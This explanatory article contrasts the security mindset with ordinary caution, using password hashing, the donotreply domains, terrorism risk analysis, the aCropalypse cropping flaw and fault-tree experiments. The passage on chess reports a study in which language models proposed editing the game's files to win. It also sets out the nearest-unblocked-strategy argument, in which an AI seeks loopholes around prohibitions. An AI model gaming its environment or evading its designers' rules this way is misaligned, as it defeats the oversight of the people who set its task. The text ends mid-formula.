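# Security mindset and ordinary caution when the possible attacks cannot all be listed

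## What is the difference between ordinary caution and the security mindset?

The security mindset is a way of thinking about safety that developed in computer security. People who have it assume that somebody is looking for the gaps they failed to foresee, and they try to make safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. Ordinary caution means guarding against risks one has already anticipated, as when a traveller keeps a photocopy of a passport. It works well against bad luck, but less well against a person who studies the precautions and looks for a way round them.

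A homeowner checks every night that the front door is locked, to keep burglars out. A burglar is an *adversary*, meaning an agent that searches for a way to bring about an outcome the defender wants to prevent. A *route* is any chain of events by which the adversary can reach that outcome, whether or not the defender has thought of it. Routes into the house include the front door, the bathroom window, and a phone call to the owner's teenage son from someone who claims to be coming about the boiler. The *attack surface* consists of all the points at which an adversary can affect a system or a person, so it includes the son as well as the window. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more narrowly, for computer systems, as the places on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or take data out.

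A *threat model* states what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what the defender assumes the adversary can and cannot do. For the house, the defender might be protecting the jewellery in the bedroom from a burglar who works alone, can force a cheap lock and has no key. A *gatekeeper* is a person or mechanism that supposedly must allow something before it can happen. The lock on the front door is a gatekeeper, and so is the owner who answers the bell. The definition includes "supposedly" because a burglar can bypass both by climbing through the bathroom window.

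People can take three attitudes to this house. A cautious owner thinks of mishaps, such as a lost key or a pan left on the stove, and takes a precaution against each. A more suspicious owner imagines burglars and fits a lock to the bathroom window, then worries about the cellar hatch and fits one there too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, coined the term *ordinary paranoia* for this second attitude, which consists of imagining attacks and blocking each one. The term comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. An owner with the security mindset asks what has to be true for the jewellery to be safe. The answer is that nobody gets into the house while it is empty. The owner doubts that this will always hold, and moves the jewellery to a bank vault.

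Ordinary caution works from a list of possible accidents, and ordinary paranoia works from a list of possible attacks. A more inventive person will write a longer list, but a route that nobody listed stays open however well the owner blocks the others. Keeping the jewellery in a bank vault protects it even from a burglar who gets into the house in a way the owner never imagined, though the owner then has to trust the bank.

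### Accidents and adversaries

Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who published an essay called *The Security Mindset* in March 2008. In it, Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address a customer wrote down. His other well-known example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

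A third case came from a student on a security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her last name. She asked who else could have collected it that way, whereas most drivers would be glad of the convenience. Schneier claims that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, and that designers of voting machines and medical devices are often too busy making their products work to consider how they could fail.

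Engineers among his readers immediately objected that a good engineer thinks about failure all the time. In probably the best reply, a commenter named Pat Cahalan said that engineers ask what happens if the wind load exceeds some figure or lightning strikes the line, but rarely ask what happens if an intelligent person causes the failure on purpose.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes this difference as one between Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, and Satan's computer, a network under an adversary's control that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) adds that Satan's computer does this repeatedly, whereas nothing directs random faults back to the same weak spot.

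A fraud against one of Britain's largest banks shows how guarding against accidents differs from guarding against an attacker. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out at night, while its central computer was busy with other work. So it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave every cash machine the key, which let the machine check PINs by itself. A criminal with a card encoder discovered that he could change the account number on his own card to another customer's, leave the encrypted PIN alone, and use his own PIN to withdraw the victim's money. He taught others to do the same. The fraud didn't require breaking the encryption, because nothing tied the PIN to the account number, and nobody at the bank had noticed that the scheme needed such a tie. Worn or scratched strips would almost never have exposed the mistake, because chance damage does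 not write another customer's valid account number next to a working PIN.

Small systems can hide such flaws too. Anderson and Needham studied cryptographic protocols, the fixed exchanges by which computers identify each other, which often involve no more than five messages. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published a protocol in 1982 that let the recipient of a message pose as its sender, and Martín Abadi noticed the flaw in 1994. Needham himself had designed a protocol with Michael Schroeder in 1978, and seventeen years later Gavin Lowe showed that a third party could relay messages between two users and pose as one of them. Anderson and Needham write that designers can check a protocol against every known mistake, but that now and then "someone comes up with a new and pernicious twist".

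Yudkowsky emphasizes an adversary's search for failures rather than their malice. Someone who understands a system and searches it may quickly find an input so rare that chance would not produce it before the end of the universe. The adversary need not be cleverer than the defender to find such an input, and if the system has no bad states, even a much cleverer adversary gains nothing by searching.

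### The password file

Yudkowsky's main example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest design keeps every user's name and password in a file and compares what a user types with it. The danger is that anyone who reads the file can log in as any user.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer starts by hiding the file in a specially protected part of the disk. But this requires extra code, and because that code runs rarely, its bugs can survive for a long time. There may also be some way to read the disk that bypasses the code. So the programmer encrypts the file. The computer then has to decrypt it whenever somebody logs in, so the key is on the machine too. An adversary who can steal the file may be able to steal the key, so the programmer hides the key in a different place.

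The programmer could also encrypt the key, hide the second key, and continue until there are seven, but the extra keys would probably add little protection. If an adversary had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But the chances are not independent. An adversary who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other six keys are on the same disk, so the chance of finding each of them is close to one. The extra code may even reduce security, since the bug that exposes the disk could be in the routine that hides the fourth key.

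The last step is to stop storing passwords. A one-way hash is a function that is easy to calculate but that nobody has a practical way to reverse. When a user chooses a password, the system calculates its hash, stores the hash and discards the password. At each login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An adversary who copies the file gets the hashes, but typing one into the login screen does not work because the system hashes it again.

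Why call this a difference in kind, and not simply a better trick? Under every earlier arrangement the machine could still reconstruct the password, since it had to do so at each login, and an adversary needed only to induce it to do so at the wrong time. Safety rested on the claim that nobody unauthorised can read certain parts of the disk, and each new hiding place was another obstacle in front of that claim. Hashing takes the claim out of the argument. A sensible designer still protects the file, but as a second line of defence in case the hash function turns out to be weak. (Yudkowsky grants that the categories are fuzzy, and some would place the attitudes on a single scale.)

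Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, describe how the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories actually made this change. Early Unix kept the actual passwords in a heavily guarded file, as other shared computers did. Robert Morris had seen such a file exposed without any attack. In the early 1960s he was using a system at MIT when one administrator was editing the password file and another was editing the message of the day. A software error swapped their temporary files, and for a while the computer printed everyone's password on every terminal where somebody logged in. Backup tapes were another problem, because anyone who could pick up a tape could read it. Morris and Thompson concluded that passwords should "not appear in the system at all", which protects them from both the editing accident and the exposed tapes without anyone having to foresee either.

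An adversary who had Unix's file of hashed passwords could still guess passwords by hashing likely ones and looking for the results in the file. On the machines of the day, each guess took about 1.25 milliseconds, so a program could try a 250,000-word dictionary in five minutes and all of the roughly 309 million strings of six lower-case letters in 107 hours. Morris and Thompson collected 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely and found that 86 percent were very short, consisted of five or six letters in the simplest patterns, or appeared in a dictionary or list of names. They responded with a much slower hash function and a *salt*, a random number that the system adds to each password before hashing. With 4,096 possible salts, testing one guess against a large collection of passwords took up to 4,096 times as much work.

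Hashing let designers stop assuming that nobody reads the password file, but they then had to assume that nobody can reverse the hash function and that users pick passwords that are hard to guess. The second new assumption was false for most users. Yudkowsky allows for such trades when he remarks that two true assumptions are better than one false one. The gain at Bell Laboratories was partly that Morris and Thompson could test the new assumptions. They could count bad passwords, but they had no comparable way to count undiscovered routes to the file.

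Yudkowsky suggests an exercise for finding such assumptions, though he is unsure that it works. The defender writes down why the system is safe, then keeps rewriting until the sentences state plain facts and no longer mention success or failure. "Nobody can guess the password" fails because it only restates the hope. The defender could instead claim that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits means about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. The trillion-guess limit also needs support, and Yudkowsky derives it from three smaller beliefs: that the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at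 once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these limits allow a little under 800 billion guesses.

Writing the argument out reveals a gap, because the one-second rule applies only to guesses made through the login screen. An adversary who has copied the hashes can guess on a private machine, where even 1970s hardware could make 800 guesses a second under the first Unix scheme. An installation that Morris and Thompson describe made a similar mistake. It issued its users random eight-character passwords, and searching all the possibilities would have taken 112 years. But the random number generator had only 2¹⁵ starting values, so it could produce only 32,768 passwords, and a friendly user found them all in about a minute of machine time.

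### A harmless failure

Within a week of Schneier's essay, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took up the question of what harm a tube of ants could do. His post, *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, appeared on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Without looking for a sinister use for the ants, Felten argues that security people dislike such oddities even when they can see no harm in them, because an adversary can often combine several harmless failures into a dangerous one.

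His example is an email address. Companies that send automatic messages and want no replies often list an invented sender, such as donotreply@donotreply.com. But donotreply.com was a domain anyone could buy, and Chet Faliszek, a programmer in Seattle, had bought it. Customers replied anyway, and mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the listed sender, sometimes with the full original text. According to Consumerist's *The Man Who Owns DoNotReply.com Knows All The Secrets Of The World* (2008), Faliszek received private information from customers of the bank Capital One, reports on security holes at a New Jersey bank, and details of the supplies and locations of troops in Iraq.

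Felten sees two ways the senders could have avoided this. They could have thought carefully about what mail might go to that address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that mail going to a stranger's domain was untidy and stopped it, without working out what the harm would be. He writes, "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you." "Always" is a slight overstatement, because the sender first has to notice that the mail goes somewhere. A commenter on the post suspected that the companies hadn't noticed, and had assumed that people would obey an instruction not to reply.

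Yudkowsky uses the same case to separate his two levels. An ordinarily paranoid programmer may well think of an adversary who registers the domain, judge it unlikely, and turn to something more urgent. A programmer with the security mindset notices the assumption that replies to this address go nowhere, and looks for a design that does not depend on it. Similarly, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, count any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even before anyone has shown how to steal data with it, because a crash proves that the code does not behave as they assumed.

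The better design was easy to adopt. Adam Shostack's blog, in *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own*, pointed out at the time that a company can use a donotreply address at its own domain, and that internet standards already reserve certain names for such purposes. Many senders used neither. The Russian magazine Xakep, in *Исследователь купил домен noreply.net и получает сотни тысяч писем* (2026), reports that the security researcher Cory Solovewicz, who owns noreply.net, had received 401,796 messages there since December 2024, 28,365 of them with attachments. Another researcher, Mike Sheward, paid about $15 for deleteduser.com and received mail from three organisations within the hour. Digital Trends' *This bizarre email flaw is leaking corporate secrets* explains that some companies put such placeholder addresses on accounts that no longer exist, assuming that nobody can read what arrives.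 Xakep mentions that companies can avoid relying on this assumption by using addresses that end in .invalid, which the standards reserve so that no real domain can ever have that ending.

By 2026 the failure also had a consequence that Felten's post does not mention. People who do not want to give a website their real address often type a made-up one, and many companies open the account without checking it. Spam Resource (2026), a blog about the email industry, warns that whoever owns the domain in the made-up address could request a password reset, receive the link and take over the account, including any stored credit card. A company that had thought hard about bounced messages in 2008 could easily have missed this attack, but confirming every address before opening an account would have blocked it even if nobody had thought of it.

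The case so far for the security mindset rests on examples that practitioners chose because they make the point well. *The security mindset*, by Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, describes this mindset as a way of thinking that some security professionals believe gives them an advantage in their work, but that belief is weaker evidence than a measured difference in results. The examples show only that the trouble with the bank's cash machines, the early password files and the donotreply.com addresses came through routes that the people in charge had not listed.

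## Why can the possible attacks not be listed in full?

A program that reads one kilobyte of input at a time can receive 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰, because a kilobyte is 8,000 bits and each is a 0 or a 1. In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of these inputs make the program do something its designer never intended. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in every 10²³⁰⁰. If the program had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, it would have received about 4 × 10²⁶ by now, and the chance that any of them was one of the 10¹⁰⁰ would be about 1 in 10²²⁷³.

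An adversary who understands the program can work out a harmful input instead of trying inputs at random. Yudkowsky mentions a mistake called a buffer overflow, in which the program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some text and never checks that the text fits. A longer text spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the code that the computer will run next. The adversary can count the characters that fill the space and put an address of their own choice straight after them, getting it right the first time. If the address is eight bytes long, a random input would contain the right one about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tries a second. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, puts errors in handling memory at 80 percent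 of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in practice, although the philanthropist in Yudkowsky's dialogue doubts that such an attack is likely to matter.

A long record without accidents is therefore poor evidence of safety from attack. After N random trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the share of bad inputs is below about 3/N. Even if the trials had run since the Big Bang without a failure, there could still be nearly 10²³⁷⁴ bad inputs, and an attacker needs only one. Testers can improve on chance with *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. But Böhme reports that someone reading the code of Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders, found a one-line bug that years of fuzzing had missed and that an attacker could have used to disable the program.

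### Adversaries who change their plans

Terrorists might switch to another city if builders reinforce their first target, but reinforcing buildings does not change where an earthquake strikes. This difference caused a long argument over how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its priorities. The department had adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. In its simplest form, analysts multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised this formula as a guide to spending.

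In the same year, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the department's assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it. One fundamental fault was that experts had supplied fixed probabilities for the terrorists' choices, as they might for a natural disaster. The committee wanted analysts to work out these probabilities from the terrorists' goals and what the terrorists can see of the defences.

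Fixed probabilities can become wrong once the attacker learns them. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a simple case in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. That leaves the middle one, so the attacks the experts called most likely have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead trust the experts and try whichever attack they rated most likely to succeed. Then any ranking would come true, even one produced by a random number generator.

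Keeping the analysis secret would not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it, 100,000 if the defender has spent the whole budget defending against that plan, and 200,000 if the defender has split the budget between the two. The obvious advice is to spend the whole budget defending against B.

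But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which then works 30 percent of the time. On average, spending everything on B now saves 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker can research both plans, and prefers A when both would work, the gap becomes much larger. The example's figures give these expected deaths:

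| Defence | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each plan would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Budget split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender may have no idea which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which here means splitting the budget. Compared with the alternative, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker learns nothing and 198,000 fewer if the attacker learns everything.

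Records of past attacks can also mislead. Suppose attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times out of 1,100, and attacks of type B only 110 times out of 1,011. Type A looks about four times as likely to succeed, so the defender strengthens the defences against it. But the attackers know that their elite members carried out most of the type A attacks and their ordinary members most of the type B attacks, which the totals don't show. Elite members succeeded in half of their type A attacks and in 10 of their 11 type B attacks. Ordinary members succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. Both groups do about twice as well with B, so a defence that pushes them from A to B would roughly double their success rate.

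The risk analyst Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, though invented numbers cannot show how often real rankings mislead. Their own calculation also covers only listed attacks. Splitting the budget hedges against uncertainty about whether the attacker will choose A or B, but not against a plan C that the defender has never considered. They also advise building power grids and other infrastructure that can keep working through many kinds of disruption, which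 depends less on having thought of every plan.

Blocking one kind of attack can lead adversaries to switch to another. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, warn against treating such switching as inevitable. They cite a long line of research on ordinary crime in which preventing one offence often reduced crime against other targets too.

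Computer attackers also move to the next easiest target when defenders block a popular kind of attack, according to Böhme, but that target may be much harder. For several years, hackers needed only a few weeks to remove Apple's restrictions from each new iPhone. In 2022, two researchers who had just done this said that being able to read and write the core of the phone's memory, which had once been enough, still left them with eight months of work. Brokers were then paying $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of unknown flaws that gave lasting control of a phone, and one later offered $20 million. Blocking listed attacks can therefore make an adversary's work slower and more expensive even when other routes stay open.

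### Chess away from the board

If a defender could list every possible attack and block them all, the adversary would have nothing to switch to. Such a complete list is possible in tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions. A computer can check them all and prove that a player who makes no mistakes never loses. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules still make some outcomes impossible. Even the best player cannot checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop.

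When two people play chess in a room, even a complete list of chess moves leaves out many of the ways one could attack the other. A player could bribe or drug the opponent, swap pieces while the opponent looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. *Queen's Gambit Redux* (bne IntelliNews, 2024) reports that the Chess Federation of Russia suspended a player in August 2024 over allegations that she had spilled mercury near her opponent's board at a tournament in Dagestan.

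The tournament room is a *rich domain*, a setting too large and irregular for the defender to search all strategies or rule out whole classes of them. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because the defender can search it completely. Chess on paper is too large to search, but its rules firmly limit what can happen. The defender in the tournament room can neither search all the strategies nor rely on the rules. Whether a domain is rich also depends on the defender, since even tic-tac-toe is too complicated for a small child to search.

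Most practical settings are rich, because real things affect one another in many ways. Even tic-tac-toe becomes richer when it runs on a computer. In *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025), language models read a description of a hopeless game and the files that ran it. Some proposed editing the files, mostly when their instructions emphasized winning. The count of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs also assumes a one-kilobyte limit, which an adversary may not respect. Yudkowsky remarks that a security professional would ask what happens if somebody sends a megabyte instead. An adversary might also ignore the input and steal the computer.

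*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from Arbital, a website with explanations of AI safety problems, describes what happens when a designer keeps adding prohibitions in a rich domain. Suppose an AI system has the goal of making people happy, and its designers discover that it plans to give everyone heroin. If they forbid heroin, the system will still search for the highest-scoring option that the rules allow, which is probably another drug or trick with much the same effect. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be certain that none of them plays the same role.

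The argument requires a rich domain, a search that selects actions by their results, and designers who cannot say exactly what they want. Chess is complicated, but a chess program does not need endless prohibitions because the rules define a win exactly. This part of the argument is theoretical. As practical evidence, the article cites businesses that lose a profitable scheme to a new law and adopt another that barely complies with its wording. It concedes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for an algorithm, but the parallel suggests that the pattern does not depend on any feature unique to computers.

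### The cropped pictures

To list the possible attacks, developers need to know what has to be true for a system to be safe, and they may miss some of those conditions too. Böhme's clearest example is Markup, a picture editor that Google added to Android in 2018. People used it to crop pictures before sharing them, perhaps to remove the number from a photo of a credit card. In 2023 Simon Aarons and David Buchanan showed that they could often recover part of what the user had cut off.

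Böhme writes that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped. Buchanan gives a different explanation, quoted in Daring Fireball's *‘aCropalypse’* (2023). Markup wrote the cropped picture over the original file but did not shorten the file. If the original took up 1,000 kilobytes and the cropped version 300, the file then held 300 kilobytes of the new picture followed by the last 700 of the old one. An adversary could analyse how the picture was compressed and rebuild part of the original from those leftovers.

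The mistake was one missing letter. A program that opens a file for writing has to tell the operating system whether to discard the old contents. Markup used the code "w", which discarded them in earlier versions of Android and still does in many similar systems. Google had since changed the meaning of "w", so programmers who wanted to discard the old contents had to write "wt" instead. According to Buchanan, Google did not document the change until some time after it received a bug report about it.

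Nobody noticed the problem for years because the cropped pictures looked right. Image viewers ignore anything after the end of the picture, in keeping with an old internet principle that programs should be tolerant about what they accept. *The Acropalypse vulnerability in Windows Snip and Sketch, lessons for developer-centered security* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023) suggests that stricter viewers, which reject faulty files, could have exposed the problem earlier.

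A developer who tests a cropping tool will naturally check that the picture shows only the part the user kept. The missing requirement was that the file should contain nothing else. Once somebody has stated this requirement, it is easy to test by cropping a large picture to a small one and seeing whether the file shrinks. Böhme uses the term *unknown unknowns* for requirements like this, which people recognise only after an attacker has exploited their absence.

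The person who wrote the Bentham's Gaze post already knew about the requirement, though, having found a similar problem with the small preview images in JPEG files in 2004. Shortly after the news about Markup, someone noticed that Snip and Sketch, an unrelated screenshot tool for Windows, had the same flaw. Its developers had used a Microsoft function that lets the user choose where to save a file. The documentation said the chosen file would be empty, but an existing file kept its old contents. Developers who knew about the 2004 case might have caught both flaws, so learning from other people's mistakes does improve a list of possible attacks. But it did not make the list complete at Google or Microsoft, and having two independent teams build the same kind of tool did not help either.

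Aarons and Buchanan reported the flaw in January 2023 and Google fixed it in March. Security Affairs' *Acropalypse flaw in Google Pixel's Markup tool* points out that the fix could not protect pictures people had already shared. Buchanan wrote a program to search his own old messages and found many vulnerable images, including a cropped screenshot of an eBay order confirmation.

### Böhme's nine challenges

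Böhme uses the cropped pictures as part of a general theory of why security claims fail. He identifies nine challenges and divides them into problems with defining security, with reasoning about it, and with the people and organisations involved.

To define security, developers have to know every property the system needs. Markup's developers missed one. The team that proved the seL4 operating system kernel kept secrets also missed one, and the Spectre attack later showed that secrets could leak through timing. Developers also have to turn each property into an exact rule, and an attacker may be able to obey the rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a developer who wants to stop attackers from running their own code might write a *block-list*, a rule that permits everything except named items, and put the most dangerous system functions on it. The developer may forget a function,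 and attackers also have ways to run code without using any of these functions.

People reason about the security of a simplified model of a system, while attackers deal with the real system, where the model's assumptions may be false. Böhme describes work by Bognar and colleagues, who examined two designs for protected areas inside a chip, both of which other researchers had proved secure. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, including that all the parts used the same key size, and showed how to exploit each of them.

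Every model is also an *abstraction* that leaves out details. Cryptographers have great confidence in the hash function SHA-3, but the most widely used program for calculating it contained a buffer overflow. An attacker could use this to find an input that matched a given hash, which a one-way hash should prevent. A careful programmer may add an instruction to erase a password from memory after use. The compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, may remove that instruction to save time because the program never reads that memory again. The program gives the same results, but the password stays in memory. Models can also leave out physical details, and researchers have recovered secret keys by filming the power light on a device.

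Testing has a different weakness. It covers only some of the ways a program can run, so it cannot support a claim about all of them. This was the problem with Suricata. Finally, mathematics sets *fundamental limits*. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. In practice, automatic tools either miss some real flaws or report flaws that do not exist, sometimes so many that developers overlook the real ones.

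The remaining three challenges come from people and organisations. Anyone who checks a system has to trust the tools they check it with. Ken Thompson demonstrated this with a compiler that secretly adds a weakness to the programs it compiles. It also adds the code that does this to every new copy of itself, so its author can delete that code from the published source and the working compiler will still contain it, but someone who reads the source will find nothing wrong.

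People also want things other than security. Microsoft's browser team found that turning off a feature that makes web pages run faster could have stopped about half of the observed attacks on Chrome, but users like fast browsers. A system may also appear secure only because nobody has had a good reason to attack it. If its users later keep money in it, attackers may discover flaws that were there all along.

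Böhme concludes that people must generally assume that any sufficiently large system contains flaws an attacker can use. His argument shows that a defender who has found no more flaws cannot infer that none are left. It does not quite prove that every sufficiently large system has one. He chose his cases to illustrate the theory, and some fit several categories. Timing attacks, for example, appear as a missing requirement, a badly defined rule and a neglected physical detail. A defender who accepts only the weaker conclusion would still take much the same precautions as one who accepts the stronger.

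He does not think defence is futile, and counts formally proven software among the most secure ever built. He advises attacking a system even after it has been proven secure, and treating every successful attack as a counterexample. The defenders then repair the system and change the method that missed the flaw so that it catches the most general version of the mistake. For the cropped pictures, the general version is any program that saves a short file over a longer one without discarding the old contents. Bentham's Gaze proposes looking for this mistake on Windows by searching a log of file activity for programs that open a non-empty file and start writing before they have emptied it.

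## Do people notice what is missing from a list of risks?

The developers of Android's cropping tool missed a requirement, and nobody noticed for years. Psychologists have measured how well people notice such gaps by showing them a list of causes with some left out. The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), used the familiar problem of a car that will not start.

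A *fault tree* is a diagram that divides the ways something can go wrong into branches, and each branch into more specific causes. Engineers use them to estimate how often a complicated system will fail. The tree for the car had six named branches: a weak battery, a defective starting system, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. The battery branch was detailed enough to mention that packages on the front seat of 1974 models could slowly drain the battery. A seventh branch, "all other problems", was the *catch-all*, the entry in a list of risks that covers everything the list does not name.

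The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree. A second group of 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group of 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. In the instructions, the researchers told every group that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

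Removing a branch from a diagram does not stop cars from breaking down in that way, so the missing delays should have moved to the catch-all. Students with the full tree attributed 19.5 delays to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to other problems, which makes 46.8. Students whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have put about 47 delays under "all other problems". They put 14 there. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the figures for these groups and for professional car mechanics who did the same task:

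| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Catch-all in the full tree | What the catch-all should have become | What it became | Part of the missing delays that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

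The 29 students answered almost as if the three missing branches did not exist. Removing those branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up the rest to total 100 gives the battery 43.2 delays, the fuel system 31.6, the engine 12.4 and the catch-all 12.8. The 29 students' averages were 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same shortened tree, the students moved only 16 percent of the missing delays to the catch-all, while the mechanics moved 41 percent, though that means they still overlooked more than half. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so chance could account for some of the difference between the mechanics and the students.

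The researchers did not check how often cars really fail for each reason. With the full tree, the mechanics attributed 41 delays in 100 to the battery and the students attributed 26, so at least one group's estimate must have been well off. The experiment shows that similar people gave very different answers depending on which branches were drawn, but it does not show that the full tree led to correct answers.

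A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start from all causes combined. If this carries over to attacks, a defender with a short list will underestimate the unlisted attacks and will also think the whole system is safer than a defender with a longer list would.

### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

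Psychologists call this error *pruning bias*, because the experimenter prunes branches from the tree. One explanation is *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, since common things are usually easy to remember. But Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people judged homicide a more frequent cause of death than diabetes, which killed about twice as many Americans. The two newspapers they examined ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. They also cite Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962 and blamed poor flood control partly on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

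On this explanation, a drawn branch makes people think of dirty spark plugs and faulty coils, while the words "all other problems" bring little to mind. There are at least two other possible explanations. The branches may be *ambiguous*, so that people count a missing cause under a branch that is still there. For example, a driver whose tree has no battery branch might count a flat battery as a defective starting system. Or the tree may be too *credible*, because people assume that an expert drew it and included everything important. In that case, it would be reasonable for them to give the catch-all branch a small share, even though the diagram misled them.

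In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations. They varied how credible a cover story made the tree, separately observed which causes people could think of, and had people sort causes into branches. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity that a tree's designer could not remove added to the error. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

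The original instructions had already warned the students that the list was probably incomplete, and they still left the catch-all far too small. This suggests that the tree's credibility was not the cause. General instruction about overconfidence seems to help only somewhat. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on how to match their confidence to their accuracy, then gave odds of 50 to 1 or better on about a third of their answers. At those odds, at least 98 percent of the answers should have been correct, but only 83 percent were.

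Another remedy is to have people think of further causes themselves before they estimate. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) proposed this in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, which found the bias among professional managers. Four later experiments, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), suggest that this can backfire. People who had to think of many reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who had to think of only a few. Finding many reasons was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few were left.

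This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they remembered rather than on how hard it was to remember them. They also had a smaller pruning bias, though they still gave the catch-all category too little probability. So an hour spent thinking of further attacks may give an experienced analyst a better estimate but make a beginner more confident that the list is complete.

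### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, written s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If someone has to choose between hypotheses A and B, the judged probability of A is

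P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

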